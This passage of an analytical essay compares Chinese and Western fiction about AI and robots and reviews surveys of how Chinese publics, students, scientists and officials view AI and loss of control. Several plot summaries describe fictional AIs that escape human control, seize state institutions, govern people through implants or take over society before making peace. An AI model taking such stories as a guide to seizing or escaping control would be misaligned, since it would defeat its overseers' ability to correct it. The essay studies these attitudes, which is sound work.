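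In Del Rey's story, the American one of the pair, the machine is an uncomplicated helper that poses no danger. Wei starts from almost the same fantasy but shows why it would make a man miserable.

More than forty years separate the two stories, though, and attitudes to marriage changed in that time. Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* (1972) is closer to Wei's story in date and spirit. In it, the men of an American suburb kill their wives and replace them with docile robots. In both stories, the danger comes from what husbands want. Levin's husbands go unpunished and keep their robots, while Wei's hero ends up in court over a divorce from his robot wife.

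Robots go to court in American fiction too, so Wei's use of a court is weak evidence of a Chinese habit of taking problems to the authorities. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), the robot Andrew spends much of his life seeking legal recognition as a human being.

### When the network fails

E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops" in 1909, about ninety years before Han Song's *Fire Star over America*. Forster's characters live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music and something much like video calls. They come to worship the Machine, but nobody understands all of it any more. When it starts to fail, nobody can repair it, and they die.

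Han's network, Armando, also harms people by breaking down once they can no longer live without it. Neither machine is hostile, and no state, group or hero prevents the collapse in either story.

The endings differ more. Forster leaves some exiles alive on the Earth's surface, and a dying character insists that humanity has learned its lesson and will never restart the Machine. Han's narrator may never have left the network. The cultural account would predict roughly this contrast between an English author who rejects the technology and a Chinese author who cannot imagine a way out of it, although Han does not make staying inside attractive.

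Hao Jingfang's "Humanity's Island", which Huang discusses at length, has an ending more like Forster's. A global network called Zeus governs people through brain implants that make them cleverer but suppress their emotions. Kai Ke, a spaceship captain who returns to Earth after more than a century, is appalled and takes some of these people to an island beyond Zeus's reach. Whether this comparison shows a difference therefore depends on which Chinese author is chosen.

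### Asimov's warm robots and Hao's cold ones

Huang's main comparison of AI stories is between Asimov's *The Complete Robot*, a collection of 31 stories written between 1939 and 1977, and *Humanity's Other Shore*, the 2017 book that contains all of Hao's stories mentioned above. Asimov's robots grow more human as they become more advanced, and some have feelings. Two robots decide that they are superior to people and should give the orders, but they do so by classifying themselves as the better sort of human.

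Hao's AI develops in the opposite direction. Zeus dismisses free will as a misconception and treats people as parts of a system to optimise. In "The Question of Love", the most advanced AIs live in a virtual world of data and think of humans as statistics. A daughter who has relied on the family's robot butler for companionship becomes disillusioned with him after she sees him open his chest and take out the batteries.

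This is almost the reverse of the contrast that Fung and Etienne drew, since Asimov, the American author, wrote the lovable robots. He was tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creators, which he called the "Frankenstein complex", and gave his robots the Three Laws partly to rule those plots out. Hao, who has worked on a research project about AI and employment, feared that people would start to see themselves as only their data.

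Asimov and Hao cannot represent Western and Chinese civilisation as a whole. The differences between them could come from when they wrote, since Asimov wrote most of his stories before anyone had a computer at home and Hao's book came out the year after AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Huang compared three pairs of authors in the thesis and found that their non-human characters varied with each author's historical circumstances, but that Chinese and English-language authors used similar methods to make those characters seem alien.

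*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, covers many more countries. It has chapters on Chinese philosophy, ancient Chinese attitudes to machinery and Chinese science fiction in different periods. Most of the book covers one country or region at a time, which allows depth but leaves much of the comparison to the reader.

Some Chinese scholars describe a distinctive Chinese robot as still to be created. Lin Cheng (2022) uses the phrase "third robot culture" in *The Construction of the Robot in Language and Culture*, and has written elsewhere about building one in China after those of Germany and Japan. This suggests that Chinese stories have not yet given the country a robot culture of its own.

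### Counting the stories

A count across thousands of works would be better evidence than any pair of them, and researchers have the tools to do it. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* uses computational methods to classify fictional AI, and Beentjes (2023), in *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, applies such methods to more than six decades of stories. Saiber (2019), in *Infoporn*, points to a dataset of more than 2,600 science fiction books written since 1900.

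No one seems to have used these tools to compare matched samples of Chinese and Western fiction. The results would depend heavily on which works were chosen. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, draws on more than 600 works, including several each by Asimov, Iain M. Banks and Philip K. Dick. In Banks's best-known novels, benevolent superintelligent machines run a society very well, so a sample with many of his books would make Western fiction look friendlier to AI.

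Huang Mingfen's *A Multi-dimensional Inspection of Intelligent Robot Narratives in Chinese Science Fiction Movies* (2024) is the closest thing to a broad survey of Chinese cinema on this subject. It describes nearly a hundred films, including some from Hong Kong, but doesn't count how many have friendly or hostile machines. The films contain many loyal assistants and robot girlfriends, and also many robots that commit murder. Huang calls human subjection to robots a common theme of science fiction films. In *Golden Twelve Palaces* (2016), for example, highly evolved robots seize the state's key institutions and set out to purge humanity.

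### Borrowed robots

Such films also show how much the two traditions have mixed. In one Chinese film from 2016, a robot travels back in time to kill the heroes' mother, and in another, a killer from the future goes after the man who developed too many intelligent robots. Both plots strongly resemble the *Terminator* films. Huang Mingfen partly credits Western science fiction with making intelligent robots a popular subject in China. Money and talent move in both directions, and *Transcendence*, the Western example of immortality in the table above, was a joint American, Chinese and British production.

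Chinese audiences also know the Western originals. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) earned about $113 million in China and roughly $90 million in the United States and Canada. The Chinese title of *The Matrix* means "Hacker Empire". Americans have probably seen more of these films, since Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI.

Older Western works have had a deeper influence on Chinese authors. At the seminar reported by the Berggruen Institute, Xia Jia traced the humanoid robot to Karel Čapek, whose robots are intelligent but soulless workers made for a capitalist economy. She thought people now imagine AI doing emotional work as well, because an economy that has moved beyond factories has different needs. Her own support robot, Lindy, is an example.

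Asimov's Three Laws are familiar in China. *自动机、机器人、赛博格*, a Chinese article by Liu Yongmou and Li Weibo on American images of robots, describes them in its introduction as known to everyone in debates about robot ethics. Wei created his robot wife character partly as a reply to the laws, and Hao refers to them directly in "The Question of Love".

Feng Zhang remarked that it is hard to exaggerate the influence of the British television series *Black Mirror* on a particular group of near-future stories. He named "The Question of Love", Xia Jia's "Into the River", Baoshu's "My Girl" and Chen Qiufan's "The Algorithms for Life". *Black Mirror* is usually about what people and companies do with technology that works, and it seldom features a machine uprising. Its influence may partly explain why rebellious machines are scarce in recent Chinese literary fiction.

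Han Song thinks Japan, like the West, has profoundly influenced Chinese science fiction, according to *Finding Missing Pieces of the Jigsaw Puzzle*, a survey of Chinese research on Japanese science fiction.

### The stories that travel

Foreign readers see only a small part of Chinese science fiction, and chance affects which part. Fei Dao met the translator of his story "The Storytelling Robot" at a Christmas party in Beijing in 2012. In an introduction to the story, the translator recalls being drawn to its fairy-tale feel, quiet humour and melancholy. A routine story about killer robots would probably have appealed less.

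*Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, says Chinese authors write for an increasingly global audience and are changing their goals accordingly. Huang studied "Chinese-style" science fiction in the American magazine *Clarkesworld* and on the Chinese platform Non-Exist, and argues that it presents traditional culture as an exotic departure from a Western norm. If editors favour stories that seem distinctively Chinese, their readers will overestimate how much the rest of Chinese science fiction differs from Western science fiction.

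Popular entertainment in China may be friendlier to robots than the Chinese fiction that wins praise abroad. Yang Fengyi's study of the *Boonie Bears* cartoons identifies 19 kinds of robot and emphasises how ordinary they are, unlike the fighting machines and superheroes in most Chinese robot cartoons. Fiction that wins prizes in China can be friendly to robots too. The robot in *Living With Robots*, a collection that won a Chinese Nebula Award in 2023, is clumsy, endearing and "utterly unthreatening", according to the state magazine Beijing Review (2026).

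But Western popular culture has its own harmless robots, and some Western films make Asia the home of good AI. In *The Creator* (2023), by the British director Gareth Edwards, the American military hunts down AI that lives peacefully with people in Asia. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (2025) places the film in a long line of Western stories that connect AI with an exotic, high-tech East. So the idea that Asians get on well with machines is partly a Western invention, and foreigners who look for it in Chinese fiction will find enough examples to confirm it.

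### Enemies who become allies

Web fiction provides the best evidence of a real difference. Bao and Chen say that conflict and war between humans and machines are the mainstream theme of the genre's robot stories, but that Chinese science fiction seldom shows robots as evil rebels. Both claims can be true if the machines fight for understandable reasons and the two sides can later reach an agreement.

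Several of the examples follow this pattern. The AI that escapes control in *千年回溯* eventually becomes the hero's ally. In *文明*, a powerful machine signs a peace treaty with humanity after a long struggle. In *第一序列*, an AI called Zero gains complete control over human society and then gives it up, leaving its data to a newborn AI for a human couple to raise. *地球纪元* is an exception, because humans simply defeat the robot army.

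Bao and Chen explain this partly by a traditional Chinese emphasis on treating neighbours well, which fits the cultural account. They also point to the confidence of a country that is modernising fast, which fits the state-and-growth account. There is a commercial explanation too, since an author who has to produce hundreds more chapters can reuse a former enemy. Bao and Chen think Chinese and Western attitudes, which differed clearly in older science fiction, are converging in web fiction.

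Machines in Western stories sometimes change sides too. A reprogrammed killer robot is the hero of *Terminator 2*, and the original *Matrix* trilogy ends with a truce. Still, Virginia Conn's impression that robot uprisings are rarer in Chinese stories is plausible, and reconciliation after an uprising may well be more common in them. The difference is probably modest and lies in how often machines are evil and what happens to them afterwards. Chinese authors are as capable as Western ones of imagining AI that escapes control, ruins lives or threatens everyone on Earth.

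A reader might learn from the typical ending of these web novels that people can lose control of AI, survive, and make friends with it later. That is reassuring only if people who lost control of a real system would have time to do the same.

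## What surveys show about the Chinese public

If Chinese and Western stories about AI differ only modestly, those stories alone are unlikely to explain a very large difference in opinion. The size of that difference depends on what pollsters ask.

Most of the figures people quote come from three surveys. Ipsos, a French polling company, has surveyed attitudes to AI in many countries since 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses its 2025 results. Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for that year, though it may not have published them itself. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 47 countries, and Edelman, a public relations company, surveyed five for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

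| Survey | Date and sample | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March and April 2025; 23,216 adults in 30 countries, with Chinese data supplied by Ipsos | Do products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks? | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025; online, 1,001 to 1,098 people per country | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks "for you personally"? | 69% | 35% |
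| Same survey | Same | Are current rules and safeguards adequate? | 69% | 29% |
| Same survey | Same | Is regulation of AI needed? | 63% | About 72% |
| Edelman | 17 to 27 October 2025; online, about 1,000 people per country | Do you trust AI? | 87% | 32% |
| Same survey | Same | Do you embrace the growing use of AI? | 54% | 17% |
| Same survey | Same | Do you reject it? | 10% | 49% |

The Ipsos percentages are the rounded figures from Zilan Qian's Asterisk essay. All three surveys predate the price rises and the queues for OpenClaw in 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

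### Trusting AI and wanting more of it

Edelman's figure of 87% for trust in AI among Chinese respondents includes everyone who chose six or higher on a nine-point scale. Only 54% said they embraced the growing use of AI, so at least 33% trust AI but don't embrace its growing use. The same people answered both questions, but the gap between China and the United States is 55 points on trust and 37 on embracing AI.

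The University of Melbourne and KPMG figures should be read with care for a different reason. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, or AI that helps employers choose staff. The 69% therefore combines answers about quite different subjects. Someone thinking about cancer scans could say that the benefits outweigh the risks and still fear a superintelligence.

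The same researchers also measured expected benefits and concern about risks separately on a five-point scale. Chinese respondents averaged 3.7 for benefits and 3.1 for risks, while Americans averaged 3.1 and 3.4. The two publics differed about twice as much on benefits as on risks. China had the smallest share of people who were at least moderately concerned about the risks, but that share was still 67%. Greece had the largest, at 87%.

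### A recent gap in worry

The researchers had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. At that time, Chinese and American respondents both had an average score of 2.6 for worry about AI. Two years later, the American score had risen to 3.0 and the Chinese score had fallen to 2.4. China was the only one of the 17 countries where the score fell.

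In 2022, Chinese people were already much more positive than Americans about relying on AI and about whether its benefits outweighed its risks, so this difference in attitude is older than the difference in worry. The second survey finished just before DeepSeek became world-famous in late January 2025, so national pride in DeepSeek cannot explain the lower level of worry.

This counts against the cultural account. If the stories Chinese people grew up with had made them less afraid of AI, they should already have been less worried than Americans in 2022. Stories may affect people's fears only once the technology seems real. Americans who tried ChatGPT may have thought of *The Terminator*, while Chinese users of similar chatbots thought of something less frightening. But the official promotion of AI, or differences in the news people read in the two countries, could explain the gap just as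 well.

The survey results conflict on whether Chinese people have become more positive about AI. According to Stanford HAI, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG data, the average score for benefits against risks fell slightly from 5.4 to 5.2 between 2022 and 2024. People may like the products more as the products improve, while also becoming more aware of the risks.

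### Jobs, privacy and crime

Researchers from the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about 13 possible harms from AI. Job loss was the top or joint top worry in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In the other countries, people worried most about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact.

S&P Global found that about half of people in both China and the United States think AI might replace their jobs. Yet Stanford HAI lists China among the countries most hopeful that AI will improve people's own jobs and the job market as a whole. A programmer could hold both views if she thinks AI will take over her present job and help her get a better one.

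Edelman also asked respondents whether people like them were more likely to be left behind by generative AI or to gain real advantages from it. Poorer people were more pessimistic than richer people in both China and the United States, but 36% of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 47% of the richest quarter of Americans.

In a 2018 survey by the state broadcaster CCTV and the technology company Tencent, 76.3% of respondents saw AI as a threat to their privacy. More recently, Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month why they did not use it more. In China, 43% cited concern about their data or distrust of the technology, compared with 70% in the United States. This was the most common kind of reason in China, slightly ahead of having no need for AI or no opportunity to use it. The two surveys' questions are too different to show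 whether Chinese people have become less worried about privacy since 2018.

Chinese respondents are optimistic about AI even though many have seen it go wrong. According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG summary for China, 51% had experienced or seen harm from AI, most often inaccurate results, and 70% were unsure whether they could trust online content because it might be AI-generated.

### Support for regulation

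The Chinese public is enthusiastic about AI but also supports regulating it. In the same survey, 63% thought regulation was needed and 86% wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation. Most people in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said there was already too much regulation. China had no such majority, although its public is at least as keen on AI as the public in most of those countries.

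China differs from the United States in what people think of the existing rules. About 72% of Americans wanted regulation and only 29% found current safeguards adequate, so most American supporters of regulation want something new. In China, 69% found the safeguards adequate, so many people must have said both that regulation is needed and that the present rules are good enough. Their support for regulation may simply be approval of what the government already does.

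In China, 49% of respondents were aware of laws or policies on AI, the highest share in any of the 47 countries surveyed and far above the overall figure of 17%. China had by then introduced rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, so these respondents had specific rules in mind. However, such rules do not always work. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a New York Times report about a Chinese feminist group that found tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes circulating openly on social media. The group tried to report the images, without success.

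People who thought the safeguards adequate were much more likely to trust AI. The correlation across the whole University of Melbourne and KPMG sample was 0.67, which is very high for a survey of opinions. The state-and-growth account predicts this, but trusting AI could also lead people to judge the safeguards adequate, because people who like AI have little reason to find fault with its rules.

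These polls give no Chinese figures on trust in the government over AI, which is the evidence the state-and-growth account most needs. Ipsos asks people whether they trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and the figures Stanford HAI prints range from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore, but they don't include China. Edelman asked people in the other four countries it surveyed whether government leaders tell the truth about generative AI, but left the question out in China.

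### Asking about loss of control

The 13 harms in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey do not include loss of control. The closest is "system failure", which would cover an ordinary fault such as a crashed hospital computer. Academic researchers have mostly studied the same kinds of harm. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, describes it as surprising that AGI was almost absent from them. About 8% of the studies covered China, compared with 28% for the United States.

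Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, did ask about loss of control. They wrote 71 short scenarios for the next decade, from AI creating jobs to AI destroying humanity. On a scale from −100 to +100, 60 Chinese and 52 German participants rated how likely, risky, beneficial and, overall, desirable each one was. The average desirability rating was +20 among the Chinese participants and −12 among the Germans. The Chinese participants also saw less risk and more benefit.

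The Germans rated AI destroying humanity as one of the least likely outcomes, at −54. The Chinese thought it least likely that AI would make political decisions, at −42, followed by making hiring decisions and having a sense of humour, both at about −38. They must therefore have rated the destruction of humanity at about −38 or higher. They also rated AI surpassing human intelligence among the riskiest scenarios. Taken at face value, the results show that the Germans disliked more of what AI might do but were more confident that it would not destroy humanity.

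These results are weak evidence. Each participant saw only 15 of the scenarios, so about a dozen Chinese people rated each one. They were also a convenience sample. The researchers passed the survey around their personal networks, and a Chinese graduate student sent it to friends, colleagues and family. Half of the Chinese participants were under 28. Some answers are hard to believe. The Chinese participants rated AI supervising their private lives as less beneficial than AI destroying humanity, and the Germans rated AI increasing social justice as extremely risky.

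The averages over all 71 scenarios are more reliable. The researchers also worked out how well perceived risks and benefits predicted the overall value people gave each scenario. Risks and benefits counted about equally for the Chinese participants, while benefits counted about twice as much as risks for the Germans. The Chinese participants were therefore optimistic even though they took risks into account. The two groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, in which people rate broad positive and negative statements.

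An earlier comparison of Germans and Chinese, by the psychologist Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues in 2022, found that the Chinese accepted AI more. But according to Brauner and colleagues, it found no such difference in fear. The 2022 scores for worry in China and the United States show the same pattern. Sindermann's measure of fear combines a general question with two predictions, that AI will destroy humankind and that it will cause many job losses, so someone who fears extinction could get the same score as someone who fears job losses.

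More specific evidence comes only from students, who are not typical of the public. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that they ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

### Other countries and older people

Comparing more countries tests the rival accounts better than comparing only China with the United States. Fung and Etienne described the Japanese as fairly optimistic about AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 41% of Japanese respondents said the benefits outweighed the risks, just below the 47-country average and far closer to the American 35% than to the Chinese 69%. The figure was 49% in South Korea and 47% in Singapore.

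Japan no longer looks like a country that loves AI despite its dystopian stories, which removes one objection to the cultural account. But Japan also has Astro Boy and a long tradition of friendly robots, and the account is weaker because these have not produced enthusiasm close to China's. Singapore is a problem for the philosophical version, because about three-quarters of its citizens are of Chinese descent and many grew up with Confucian and Buddhist traditions. If those traditions were the main cause, Singaporean attitudes should be closer to Chinese ones.

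The growth explanation does not fit Nigeria, which ranked highest at 74% even though incomes there have fallen over the past decade after adjusting for inflation. In India, where the economy has grown quickly, the share who saw more benefits than risks dropped from 72% to 55% in two years. Something besides rising living standards must affect how people in poorer countries see AI. AI may offer more to people without a good doctor or tutor nearby. The Nigerian respondents were also more urban and better educated than most Nigerians, as Stanford HAI points out.

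Comparing age groups is a more direct test of the claim that a closed China protected people from frightening films. If the claim is right, younger people, who grew up with Hollywood, should trust AI less than older people. In the Edelman poll, 88% of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, as did 86% of those aged 55 and over.

Still, young people in the United States, Britain and Germany trusted AI far more than old people did. If being young normally makes people more trusting of AI, something may have offset this in China, and foreign films are one possible cause. A simpler explanation is that older Chinese people already trusted AI so much that the young could not trust it much more. The Chinese national survey of about 15,000 people fits the cultural explanation better, since people in their sixties were more likely than people under 30 to agree strongly that AI is a good thing.

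S. Wang's 2025 survey of 20 countries tried to measure the effect of national culture on attitudes to AI, using standard scores for traits such as individualism. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, attitudes depended mainly on demographic differences within each country, with men, younger people and better-educated people more positive. This is compatible with the gap between China and the United States, because two countries can have very different averages even when most of the variation in opinion is within each country. But it does suggest that individualism scores explain the gap poorly.

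### Who answers and how

Online surveys in China reach an unusually educated part of the population. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG sample, 76% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree, while fewer than one in five Chinese adults had any higher education in the 2020 census. Graduates in the Chinese national survey were keener on AI than people with little schooling, so online surveys may overstate the public's enthusiasm for it.

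If people without degrees were 15 points less likely than graduates to say the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, adjusting the sample to match the census would lower the Chinese figure from 69% to about 60%, still well above the American 35%. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education. Neither adjustment accounts for people who never answer online surveys, such as elderly farmers without smartphones.

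People's habits in answering surveys are harder to correct for. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, and this may be more common in some countries. Edelman asked whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI. In China the figures were 88% for friends and family, 87% for scientists and AI researchers, and 83% for chief executives. Americans' answers varied more, from 71% for friends and family to 27% for chief executives. It seems more likely that many Chinese respondents chose a high number each time than that they trust chief executives nearly as much as their friends and families.

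A stranger result from the same poll is that 85% of Chinese respondents who trust AI agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48% of Americans who trust AI. Qian could take this as evidence for the "last bus", since people who feel they have no choice may adopt AI and say they trust it. But people who agree with most statements, including ones that seem to conflict, would also answer this way.

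Fear of criticising the government could also distort the answers. A cautious person might well say that current safeguards are adequate, because that question is about state policy. The gap between China and the United States was 40 points on that question and 34 points on the personal benefits and risks of ordinary AI products, where a cautious person has less to hide. Caution may account for some of the six-point difference, but to explain the whole gap between the countries, it would have to affect answers about products almost as strongly. It might do so, because the government promotes AI so heavily. However, 39% of the Chinese respondents were willing to tell Edelman that business leaders are not fully honest with employees about job cuts.

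Questions that make people choose between two statements are the best check on the habit of agreeing, because respondents cannot agree with both. Edelman asked such a question about being left behind by generative AI. When the income groups are weighted by size, about 27% of Chinese respondents and 53% of Americans expected to be left behind. This 26-point gap is less than half the gap on trust, and close to the 25-point gap that remains on benefits and risks after correcting for education.

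The surveys therefore still show a difference in what people expect to gain from AI, though it is much smaller than the headlines about trust imply. The difference in worry is even smaller and may have appeared only in the last few years. These surveys do not establish that the Chinese public is calmer about losing control of AI. The large ones included almost no questions about it, and in the small study that covered it, Germans were more inclined than Chinese respondents to rule out the worst outcomes.

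## What Chinese students, scientists and officials think about AI risk

Smaller and more powerful groups have said more about losing control of AI than the general public has. Students did so in a survey, and scientists, company staff and officials did so in speeches, interviews and documents.

### Students who want regulation but not a pause

In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students for the Jamestown Foundation, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. They reached students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform open only to current students, and paid respondents 3 to 20 yuan. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed.

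Corvino and Li took much of their wording from American polls, so some of the answers can be compared with American ones. The American figures below come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, except the one on AI as a threat to the human race, which comes from the pollster YouGov.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes | 70% yes |
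| Should the world pause large-scale AI development for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 51% yes, 25% no |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 49% mostly not | 72% little or not at all |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than people? | 50% agree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17% agree | 44% think it at least somewhat likely |
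| Where does AI rank among possible causes of human extinction? | Last | Last |

The students were much less likely than Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity, but they were also less likely to be relaxed about AI in their daily lives. They put misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's) last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last, so the ranking doesn't suggest any special Chinese confidence. The comparison is rough because the students were at elite universities, while the American polls covered adults of all ages and were about a year older.

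At least 28% of the students must have both wanted the government to regulate AI and opposed a pause, so they evidently did not equate regulation with slowing down.

Most (60.7%) also thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% thought it would. Leaders of the two countries later agreed, in May 2026, to start official talks on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a Tsinghua research centre.

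The students' answers on regulation and cooperation match government policy, and some students may have been cautious because they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. But they ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI. A student worried about the authorities could have chosen a safer answer, such as misinformation.

### Last on one list and third on another

Existential risk came third in that ranking of AI risks, after surveillance and misinformation, and second when counting only first choices. The same students ranked misaligned AI last as a cause of extinction, but that question compared it with other causes of extinction, not with other AI risks.

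The extinction question was about what was most likely, while the other was about what was most concerning, which allows people to take account of how bad an outcome would be. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity and a 1% chance that AI will. She would rank AI below nuclear war on the first list. On the second list, nuclear war is not an option, and she could easily worry more about a 1% chance of everyone dying than about the near certainty that some companies will use biased hiring software.

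The wording also differed. "Misaligned AI" suggests loss of control, while "existential risk" could include misuse. A minority can also put an item high in a ranking based on first choices. Surveillance came top with only 26.6%, so if most of the 17% who thought AI could threaten the human race chose existential risk first, they alone might have put it in second place.

A third of the students did not believe AI would ever be more intelligent than people. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were more doubtful than those at Peking University. The students answered before AI agents could do a day of a programmer's work, and some of the doubters have probably changed their minds since.

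### What scientists have said and signed

The Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing group run by Yi Zeng, the AI ethics researcher who drew lessons from MOSS, surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields in 2023. The Jamestown Foundation reports that 76% thought "strong AI", which covered both human-level AI and superintelligence, was possible. Most did not expect it before 2050, and around 90% did not expect it until after 2120. People who thought strong AI was that far away had little reason to worry about losing control of it, whatever stories they had grown up with.

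Some of China's most senior scientists sound very different. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, quotes the speech and profiles Yao and several colleagues.

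Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint warnings. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross. According to ChinaTalk, those present included Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Yao and Xue also co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI. Zeng signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and has raised the same danger at the UN Security Council.

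Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua told a 2023 forum that AI was only a tool and nobody need be anxious, but he also co-wrote the *Science* article and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. He may have changed his mind. He may also have been talking about jobs, since he was sharing a stage with the director Frant Gwo, who was worried about designers losing theirs. Someone can be relaxed about that and still fear losing control of much more powerful systems.

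*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three less famous figures, reports that they mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences. This is a good reason to doubt that such statements are meant to impress foreigners.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that he had expected people to lose control of robots only when they became about as intelligent as humans. Instead, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that even neural networks that are not very clever are hard to control. He also thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and so can never be completely obedient. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.

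Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The law includes no way to measure either, but Zhou's laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy, comes closest to the attitude that Bing Song attributes to Chinese philosophy. In a 2015 article he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity might merge into its grander evolution. He admitted that it was too early to tell whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2023 he signed the American open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness, but his academy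 has produced little safety research.

These men are not well suited to testing the cultural account. Yao grew up in Taiwan and spent most of his career in the United States, Zhou worked at IBM there for more than a decade, and Zhang Hongjiang worked at HP's laboratory in Silicon Valley. These three may share Western scientists' worries because they have spent so much time with them. Huang made his career in mainland China and is the most hopeful of the group about superintelligence, which fits the cultural account, but he also signed the pause letter.

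Chinese experts were still discussing their fears about AI in 2026. In June WIRED published *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, a report from a conference in Beijing's technology district with sessions on humanoid robots and on AI that keeps improving its own code. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) says experts told WIRED that competition without cooperation could bring cybersecurity disasters for both China and the US. Semafor also quoted the line "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", but it came from a scientist at MIT, so it is not evidence of Chinese alarm.

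### A safety institute that does not test models

In February 2025, several of these scientists gained an official-looking platform when the China AI Safety and Development Association launched at a summit in Paris. Its members describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

Singer and colleagues based their account of the association on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and research groups under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Several groups had wanted the role, and in 2024 rival institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

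The British institute tests advanced models before and after release. The Chinese association showed few signs of doing so, though some of its members run their own tests. Its main job was to represent China abroad. At home, the government put economic growth first. Singer and colleagues think that the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions.

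The association at least takes loss of control seriously. When France and India announced their institutes a month earlier, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. If governments' worries followed the films their citizens watch, France, with its long exposure to Hollywood, would probably have been more worried than China.

### "I want AI to replace myself"

At the end of April 2026, the technology writer Afra Wang spent nine days visiting almost every major Chinese AI laboratory with a group of foreign writers and researchers. In *Mandate of AI*, her account of the trip, she describes researchers who concentrated on the technology with "almost monastic intensity" and did not see themselves as responsible for humanity's future, whereas their counterparts in Silicon Valley often do.

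Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher in the group, attributed this partly to modesty. He thought far fewer Chinese researchers had developed opinions about the economics or long-term risks of AI, or wanted to. Wang agrees with the observation but distrusts explanations based on national temperament. She thinks there is an unwritten social contract in which companies build AI and the state decides what it is for. Under this contract, the government and the academics it funds handle questions about unemployment, inequality and the meaning of life.

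The researchers' caution supports her view. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all publicly said they are working towards AGI. But when the visitors asked about it in person, they kept hearing the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Robotics founders said they wanted to solve the labour shortage. Wang calls this "the wisdom of what not to say", since saying that AI will replace him is the safest answer an engineer can give to Westerners who are taking notes.

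This also limits what the visits can prove, because researchers would have given the visitors much the same answers however often they thought about loss of control. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff, using the questions Corvino and Li asked students, would distinguish those who think about it from those who don't.

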